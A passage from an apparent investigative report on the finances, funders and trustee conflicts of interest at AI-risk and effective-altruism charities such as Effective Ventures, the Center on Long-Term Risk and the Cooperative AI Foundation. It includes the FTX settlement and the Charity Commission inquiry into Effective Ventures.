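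These trustees may have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. In 2024 the foundation helped draft the European Union's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models. Three of its five trustees worked for such companies at the time. The foundation asked for the code to cover dangers that arise when many AI systems interact, and the drafters accepted most of its additions. One would expect a board protecting its members' employers to oppose such additions, although outsiders cannot tell what the foundation decided not to propose.

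At the Center on Long-Term Risk, the independence problem comes mainly from former staff, who make up at least half the board. They know the work well, but they oversee former colleagues and set the senior managers' pay. Torges became a trustee within about a month of leaving his job there. The trustees are also the charity's only members, so they choose new trustees themselves. A former insider can still disagree with the charity, as Clifton did when he gave up running it because he doubted its main programme.

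The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to withdraw from the decision. In its earlier policy, GovAI required this for moderate and strong conflicts, and told people with strong conflicts not to offer opinions. GovAI also acknowledged in the policy that Dafoe's position at DeepMind needed careful attention.

Withdrawing from a decision is harder on a small board. If the Cooperative AI Foundation had to make a decision about Google DeepMind, Dafoe and Graepel could step aside and leave three trustees to make it. If Effective Ventures had to make one about Coefficient Giving, only Quirk and Gruban would remain to decide.

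## Accounts, funders and the inquiry into Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures is by far the largest charity in this survey. Its income was £18.7 million in the year to June 2021, rose to £140.6 million the following year, and fell to £12.1 million by 2025, according to OpenCharities. The 2022 figure overstates the peak because it includes the income of a second charity in the United States.

| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Net assets | Employees |
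|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £18.7m | £14.1m | £23.4m | 29 |
| 2022, with the US charity | £140.6m | £79.2m | £87.6m | 92 |
| 2022, UK charity alone | £55.7m | £37.5m | £43.2m | – |
| 2023 | £62.0m | £58.3m | £46.9m | 102 |
| 2024 | £31.7m | £35.3m | £43.3m | 109 |
| 2025 | £12.1m | £37.5m | £17.8m | 68 |

The register and the accounts differ in two places. For 2022 the register lists 49 employees and the accounts list 92, perhaps because the register's figure covers only staff in Britain. For 2021 the register's income figure is £73,796 higher than the one in the accounts. The difference equals the charity's "other income" for the year, so someone probably counted that income twice.

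### What drove the peak

Effective Ventures was the sole member of its American affiliate, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, in the year to June 2022, and combined the two charities' accounts. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022), the combined income of £140.6 million included £27.8 million that the American charity already held when the year began, which the accounts treat as a donation. The American charity raised about £57 million more during the year, and the British one raised £55.7 million.

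The British charity gave up its membership of the American one in December 2022, and the figures from 2023 onwards cover only the British charity. Its own funds at June 2022 plus the 2023 surplus equal its funds at June 2023 to the pound. On a like-for-like basis, income therefore peaked in 2023, not 2022.

In 2022 the British charity received £17.0 million, almost a third of its income that year, for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it bought in April as a conference venue. Open Philanthropy, the American funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run the house. Excluding the money for Wytham Abbey, the charity's income doubled from £18.6 million to £38.7 million. GovAI, which joined in late 2021, brought in £5.6 million across the two charities in its first months.

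The British charity's income halved in the year to June 2024, falling by £30.3 million from the 2023 accounts. UKTN's *Effective altruism charity sees funding plummet after imprisonment of major donor* (2025) linked the fall to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who went to prison for fraud. But FTX and its foundation gave the charity only about £3.3 million in 2022, so the loss of FTX's own grants can explain at most about a tenth of the fall.

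### The gap in 2025

Effective Ventures spent £25.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025. Its break-up explains much of this, though direct transfers to departing projects were a fairly small part.

| Part of the gap | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of Wytham Abbey | £8.6m | 34% |
| Grants to Giving What We Can and Non-Trivial | £5.2m | 20% |
| Other spending in excess of income | £11.6m | 46% |

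The figures come from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Giving What We Can's new British charity received £4.9 million. Much of this was probably money that donors had given through its website for other charities. Non-Trivial, which runs an online fellowship for teenagers, received £0.3 million. Effective Ventures also granted £1.75 million to its American affiliate, which it had granted nothing the year before. The accounts show a similar sum, £1.81 million, as grants by 80,000 Hours, so the grant to the affiliate may have been another transfer connected with a departing project. If so, transfers explain 27% of the gap.

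The departures had a larger effect on income. The funds for 80,000 Hours, GovAI and Giving What We Can's grant-making took in £15.3 million in the year to June 2024 and £1.1 million in the next. That drop accounts for nearly three-quarters of the fall in the charity's total income. The projects kept spending what donors had already given. The 80,000 Hours fund began the year with £6.1 million, spent £5.1 million and had no net income, even though the project stayed with the charity for nine of the twelve months.

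The loss on Wytham Abbey took no cash out of the charity that year. Effective Ventures paid £15.0 million for the house and first tried to sell it at the original price. It later cut the guide price on valuers' advice and sold the house for £6 million in November 2025. Civil Society's *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale* quoted an explanation that the project "did not meet the funding bar of our major funders". Open Philanthropy had said the proceeds of any sale would support Effective Ventures' other operations.

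The charity also had free reserves of only £62,563 in June 2025, up from a deficit of £1.3 million the year before. Its net current assets were £11.7 million, enough to cover about a year's running costs, and its policy is to hold at least six months' worth. But almost all of that money was restricted to particular projects.

Staff costs fell from £10.5 million to £6.6 million as projects left. The number of employees with pay and benefits above £60,000 fell from 51 to 20, though one received more than £200,000, which nobody had in 2024.

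### The smaller charities

| Charity | Period | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38m | £1.72m |
| | 2023 | £3.04m | £2.01m |
| | 2024 | £2.31m | £2.36m |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Period ending December 2022 | £2.42m | £0.09m |
| | 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m |
| | 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's first figures on the Charity Commission register cover almost eighteen months, from its registration on 7 July 2021 to the end of 2022, although the entry labels them "31/12/2022". Its income of £3.38 million for that period averages about £2.27 million a year, slightly less than the £2.31 million it received in 2024. Annual spending roughly doubled, from an average of about £1.16 million to £2.36 million.

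The foundation's figures come from the Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation's total spending depends mainly on its grants, which fell from £1.81 million in 2023 to £1.03 million in 2024. Staff costs more than doubled over the same period, to £382,000 for an average of six employees. The largest grants in 2024 went to the University of Michigan, the University of Washington and Harvard.

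Both charities' 2025 accounts were due on 31 October 2026. Safe AI London registered only in January 2025, so it has no comparable multi-year figures.

### A charity with one main funder

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported securing $3.0 million for 2024 from Macroscopic Ventures, part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. At $1.27 to the pound, close to the 2024 average, the 2024 funding was worth about £2.36 million and the full commitment about £9 million.

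The foundation's total income in 2024 was £2.37 million, of which £2,360,012 was grants and £8,165 was event funding and other receipts. Macroscopic therefore seems to have supplied nearly all of it. The accounts don't confirm this, because the income note gives a single figure for grants without naming any funder. The foundation may also have counted some of the instalment in a different year.

The foundation's reserves make this dependence less dangerous. It aims to keep at least three months' general operating costs, about £150,000, and held £2.72 million, eighteen times as much. At its 2024 rate of spending, that would last about nineteen months without new income. The accounts describe the reserves as "way in excess" of the policy. If Macroscopic withdrew, it would have time to look for other funders or close in an orderly way, but replacing £2.4 million a year would be hard because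 the foundation has raised so little elsewhere.

The foundation earned no interest on its cash, which stood at £3.96 million at the end of 2024. Effective Ventures earned about 3.5% on its bank balances in the year to June 2025. At that rate the foundation would have earned roughly £130,000 in 2024, nearly as much as its minimum reserve.

### What accounts disclose about funders

A charity's accounts must disclose dealings with related parties, such as its trustees, their close family and organisations they control or strongly influence. The public often learns a funder's name and the size of its grants from these disclosures.

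Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) disclosed that Open Philanthropy gave it £7.1 million in the year to June 2025 (63% of its grants and donations) and £14.4 million the year before (47%). The amounts appear in the related-party note because Eli Rose, a current trustee, and Claire Zabel, who left the board in March 2024, worked for the funder and had "significant influence" over some of its grants to the charity's projects. If neither had been a trustee, the accounts could have described Open Philanthropy as the main funder without giving an amount.

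The same note lists £425,508 in grants to Effective Altruism Germany, which Patrick Gruban formerly co-directed, according to the accounts. Gruban took no part in the grant decisions. The note also lists book royalties from two former trustees, and payments of £47,020 to a senior manager's partner for consultancy and later employment.

The accounts are clearer about who received money than who gave it. They name most institutions that received large grants, but not the 224 individuals who shared £756,000 in 2025. The 2022 list shows that Effective Ventures and its American affiliate funded other organisations in this survey, including the Center on Long-Term Risk (£136,090) and Alpenglow (£223,303), the company behind the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

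The Center on Long-Term Risk discloses less about its income. Its *Annual report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* records £3.03 million in donations, of which £3.02 million was grants. The trustees mention "several charitable foundations" and name two funders, Polaris Ventures and the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation with its German and American affiliates. Neither the trustees' report nor the note on income gives an amount for any of them in 2023. The only figure given is for the previous period, when the Swiss foundation's group donated assets worth £48,611.

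The Center on Long-Term Risk directs some money that never enters its accounts. In 2023 it made three research grants from its own fund, totalling £31,533, and recommended four more, totalling £63,900, which the Swiss foundation paid. It also counts money held for it by partner organisations when measuring its reserves against one of its targets. Its own spending and bank balance therefore understate the resources available to it.

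### Polaris and Macroscopic

The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation share a funder, Macroscopic, which was formerly called Polaris. This is easy to miss because the charities use different names for it in their accounts. The Center on Long-Term Risk used Polaris in its 2023 accounts, signed in October 2024, and the Cooperative AI Foundation used Macroscopic in its 2024 accounts, signed in July 2025.

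The foundation's accounts do not show whether the $11.4 million is part of Macroscopic's initial $15 million commitment or comes on top of it.

The foundation declared no related-party transactions for 2024. Ruairi Donnelly, a former chair of the Center on Long-Term Risk, was a trustee of the foundation that year. The accounts do not list trustees' occupations, so they do not show whether Donnelly held a post at Macroscopic, or therefore whether the foundation should have declared the grant.

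The 2025 accounts should be more informative, because Jesse Clifton, who works on grants at Macroscopic, joined the board that June. If Clifton has the kind of influence there that Rose has at Open Philanthropy, the foundation should, by Effective Ventures' standard, report Macroscopic's grants as related-party transactions.

### The FTX collapse and the inquiry

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later, Effective Ventures sent the Commission a serious incident report, which charities use to report events that risk significant harm or loss. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the charity then held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates. Two of its trustees also had roles at the FTX Foundation, one as chief executive and the other as an unpaid adviser to its FTX Future Fund.

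On 2 December the trustees told the Commission that they had excluded colleagues with actual or perceived conflicts of interest from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. On 19 December the Commission opened a statutory inquiry, a formal investigation under section 46 of the Charities Act 2011, to examine whether the charity's assets were at risk and how the trustees managed their relationships with funders.

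The trustees set the FTX money aside and did not spend it. They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency, which protects people from prosecution for the main money-laundering offences when they handle money they suspect is criminal. In February 2023 they filed a second serious incident report, about a historic safeguarding incident. Their own investigation then found no wider pattern, and the Commission advised them to strengthen their procedures.

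During the inquiry, the charity took independent legal advice and agreed to return $4,246,503 to the FTX estate. The Commission played no part in the negotiations and heard about the settlement afterwards.

The inquiry also seems to have delayed the charity's accounts. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation* shows that the accounts for the year to June 2022 arrived on 6 October 2023, 159 days late. In the forum thread *Why have CEA Effective Ventures Foundation not filed*, a new board member blamed the investigation, and another reply confirmed that the charity had to resolve some related issues first. The public waited fifteen months for audited accounts of the year in which the charity's income tripled. The next two years' accounts arrived on time.

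### Two figures for the settlement

Press reports often give a much larger sum than the Commission does. For example, Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* described a charity that had received $26.8 million from FTX, but that figure is the total for two charities. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that its British and American organisations had together paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

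| Charity | Paid to the FTX estate |
|---|---|
| Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) | $4,246,503 |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $22,540,000 |
| Total | $26,786,503 |

The American figure is the total minus the British share. The Commission regulates only the British charity, so its report omits the American payment. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024) supports this reading. The British charity told the magazine that it had paid $4.3 million, which was all it had received from FTX and the foundation in 2022.

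The sum also fits the £3.3 million plus $300,000 that the charity reported holding in November 2022, which was worth roughly $4.2 million at the exchange rate of the time (about $1.19 to the pound). The pound then rose, so the charity recorded the repayment as £3,340,021.

### What the Commission found

The Commission published its findings on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed and had met their legal duties to protect the charity's money. It found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX grants had gone unmanaged or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both trustees with FTX roles resigned during the inquiry.

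Its findings about the period before the collapse were less favourable. It was not always clear whether those two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. The charity's constitution had rules on conflicts of interest, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise and report them. New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity had financial policies but did not follow or regularly review them as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

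The British charity's accounts show that its income tripled in the year to June 2022, while it took on new projects and bought a country house. Its controls apparently did not keep up. The Commission did not find that this had cost the charity money. Apart from using its powers to obtain documents, the only regulatory action it listed was formal advice in January 2024.

Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Statement from Effective Ventures Foundation* (2024) said that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". This is close to the Charity Commission's press release (2024), which reported no evidence of improper conduct by the trustees. But the statement quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees "sought to put these things right" without the first half of the sentence, which said that the inquiry had "highlighted weaknesses within the charity and its governance".

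The charity has since tightened its rules. Its 2025 accounts describe a register of conflicts, a call for disclosures at the start of every board meeting, and training for new trustees. Twenty months after the inquiry ended, the same accounts still list bad publicity from it as a current risk and refer to keeping donors informed of its progress. The trustees probably carried that passage over from an earlier year.

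The Commission also warned other charities that conflicts are more likely on small boards and where trustees have interests in organisations their charity deals with. Both conditions still apply to Effective Ventures, which has three trustees, one of them an employee of its largest funder. Open Philanthropy gave the British charity £7.1 million in the year to June 2025, more than twice what FTX gave it in 2022. But the charity now has a formal process for handling such conflicts and publishes the amount it receives from Open Philanthropy.
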